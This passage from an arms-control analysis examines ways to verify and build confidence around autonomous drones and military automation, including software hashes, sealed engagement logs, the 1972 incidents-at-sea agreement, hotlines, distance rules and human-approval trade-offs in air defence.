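Inspectors could record a cryptographic hash of the approved software, a short code calculated from the whole program that changes if anyone alters even one character. A later check would show whether a particular drone still ran the approved version. It wouldn't show how the software behaves in an unfamiliar situation, or what software runs on drones the inspectors never saw. Inspectors would learn more from studying the program itself, but they might also learn how to fool it.

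In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013), Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann suggested checking attacks afterwards instead. A country would keep a sealed record of each engagement, including what the operator saw and ordered, and give an outside body the record's hash. If an attack was disputed, the country would open the record, and the outside body could use the hash to check whether it had been altered since. This would make it harder to claim falsely, after an attack, that a human operator had ordered it. But the hash can't prove that the record was accurate when it was made, and a government at war may refuse to open it.

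### What worked at sea

The 1972 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union on incidents at sea avoided most of these problems because it limited behaviour rather than weapons. In May 1967, Soviet warships collided with the destroyer USS Walker twice in two days. A year later, a Soviet bomber crashed after flying close to an American aircraft carrier. Both navies wanted to keep watching each other without a collision starting a war.

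The agreement prohibits simulated attacks on the other side's ships and requires crews to use recognised signals when they manoeuvre close together. Each side must give notice, normally three to five days ahead, of actions on the high seas that could endanger ships or aircraft. The agreement sets no fixed minimum distance. Officers from the two navies meet every year to review complaints, mostly in private, so an admiral can admit a mistake without embarrassing the government.

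It didn't prevent deliberate confrontations. In February 1988, Soviet ships bumped two American warships in the Black Sea to push them out of waters Moscow claimed. But both sides could see what had happened and knew it was intentional, so they could argue about the law of the sea without wondering whether an attack had begun.

The agreement doesn't cover drones, because it defines aircraft as "manned" and a warship as having a crew under naval discipline. This gap mattered in March 2023, when a Russian fighter struck the propeller of an American Reaper drone over the Black Sea and the drone crashed. Extending the definitions to drones would be simple on paper, but the incentives would still differ.

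| | Crewed ships and aircraft | Uncrewed systems |
|---|---|---|
| Can the other side see a dangerous approach? | Usually | Usually |
| Who can correct it? | The captain or pilot | A distant operator, or only the software |
| Can it answer a signal? | Yes | Only if someone designed it to |
| What does its owner risk? | Lives | Equipment |

A government has less reason to keep an uncrewed boat at a safe distance than a captain whose own life is at risk, and the government can blame the software if something goes wrong.

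The United States and China have their own rules for encounters at sea and in the air. In Shanghai from 18 to 20 November 2026, officers from both countries reviewed how well they had followed those rules, according to China Military Online's *China, US hold annual session of 2026 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement* (2026). That meeting would be a natural place to discuss uncrewed vehicles. The published account doesn't mention them, although in 2016 a Chinese navy ship took an American underwater drone from the sea near the Philippines and kept it for five days.

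### Measures that need less verification

A hotline needs no inspections, but it works only if both sides are willing to talk. The American and Russian defence ministers spoke the day after the Reaper crash. When an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon the month before, the Pentagon asked for a call the same day, but China's defence minister declined.

Even a call from an untrustworthy government can be informative. Suppose half of all Russian incursions are accidents, and Russia reports 90 per cent of its accidents but also passes off 30 per cent of its deliberate incursions as accidents. A call then raises the probability that an incursion was an accident from 50 to 75 per cent, and silence lowers it to 12.5 per cent. The second figure is worrying because NATO may read an accident as an attack if the line is down.

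A warning is more useful if it includes the drones' positions, because the recipient can act on it without believing the sender's explanation. In September 2025, for example, on the night that Dutch F-35s shot down Russian drones over Poland, Russia's closest ally, Belarus, warned Polish officers that stray drones were coming. The warning required no agreement on AI, and Poland's chief of the general staff said afterwards that it had been helpful.

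Advance notice of exercises is harder to rely on. Under the Vienna Document, a European agreement on military transparency, countries announce exercises 42 days ahead if the exercises involve at least 9,000 troops or large numbers of tanks or other heavy weapons. An exercise with 2,000 drones and 300 operators would fall below those thresholds, so the rules would need a threshold for uncrewed systems. Notice also does not restrain a government that intends to attack. In February 2022, Russia held announced exercises in Belarus, ignored Ukraine's formal request to explain Russian troop movements, and then invaded Ukraine.

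The notice also has to reach the radar crews. Norway told Russia in advance about a scientific rocket it launched in January 1995, but the message never got to the Russian crews. They reported a possible missile attack, and President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was activated. Machine-readable notices could help, because software could match a radar track with an announced launch within seconds. The software should still show the officer both the track and the notice, since an attacker could announce a test to disguise a real launch.

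Markings for uncrewed vehicles could include lights or a transponder code showing that nobody is on board. This would help a crew that had permission to fire only at uncrewed aircraft. But a country can put the marking on a crewed aircraft or leave it off a drone, so no crew should fire based on a marking alone.

Distances are easier to check, because both sides have radar. If drones had to stay five kilometres from the other side's ships, one flying at 180 km/h would take 100 seconds to reach a ship, but a jet-powered drone at 600 km/h would take only 30. The jet drone would have to stay almost 17 kilometres away to give a crew the same 100 seconds, so as drones get faster, a rule based on flight time would stay useful longer than one based on distance. A drone that broke the rule might just have strayed off course, but the crew would have time to ask the other side.

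Limits on automation in nuclear warning are almost impossible to verify, but countries have more reason to keep them voluntarily, because no government gains from launching its missiles over its own software error. The nuclear powers could promise to require warnings from two independent kinds of sensor and to always show officers the two readings separately, so that they can notice a conflict like the one in Petrov's case.

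Rival states could also watch for false alarms together. In December 1999, when people feared that computers would fail at the turn of the millennium, Russian officers went to Colorado to monitor missile warning data beside American officers. While they were there, American sensors detected short-range missiles that Russia was firing at Chechnya. In 2000 the two governments agreed to build a permanent centre in Moscow, but it never opened.

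| Measure | What the other side can check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Hotline | Whether someone answers | Silence or lies |
| Notice of exercises | Whether the forces match the announcement | Cover for an attack; drones fall below old thresholds |
| Markings | Whether the vehicle displays them | False markings |
| Minimum distances | The vehicle's track on radar | Deliberate breaches |
| Limits on nuclear warning software | Very little | Secret changes |

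### Does restraint reward those who refuse it?

Five of the six NATO members that share a land border with Russia have left the treaty banning anti-personnel mines because Russia never accepted it. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland withdrew between December 2025 and February 2026, arguing that they couldn't deny themselves a weapon that Russia used freely. Norway, the sixth, stayed in.

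Løvold wants supporters of an autonomous weapons treaty to negotiate it outside the Geneva convention, so that no single country could block it. Such a treaty could influence manufacturers and make some weapons less respectable. But if Russia stayed out, countries on its border could come under the same pressure to leave as they did with the treaty banning landmines, especially if the new treaty banned something they needed for air defence.

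Requiring human approval can also weaken a defense. Suppose that in the earlier example of jet drones, approving the shot takes two of the four seconds that an AI-assisted crew needs for each drone. The four crews have time for 60 drones, but software that fired without approval would have time for 120. In an attack by 100 drones, requiring approval would let 40 through even if the defenders had enough interceptors. An adversary that skipped this step would have an advantage, and it could also use decoys to exploit the allies' strict rules.

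The case for controlling one's own systems even if adversaries don't control theirs is strongest for controls that take no time during an attack. Testing a classifier months earlier doesn't slow down a battery, and neither does a working off switch or a log of which rule the system applied. Neglecting such preparation can also lead to tighter restrictions later, as it did with Patriot in 2003. A ban on firing across the border without a minister's approval has a larger drawback, because it may delay a strike on a launch site, but the delay also leaves time to find out whether the attack was real.

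One country's restraint can even stop a spiral between two automated systems. In the earlier example, multipliers of 0.9 for A and 1.3 for B raised alert levels by 17 per cent a round. If A lowered its multiplier to 0.75, the product of the two would fall to 0.975, and both alert levels would drop by about a third over 15 rounds without any promise from B. A would be less prepared if B really intended to attack, and B could restart the spiral by raising its multiplier to 1.4. But alert levels would then only double in 15 rounds, instead of growing more than tenfold as they did before.
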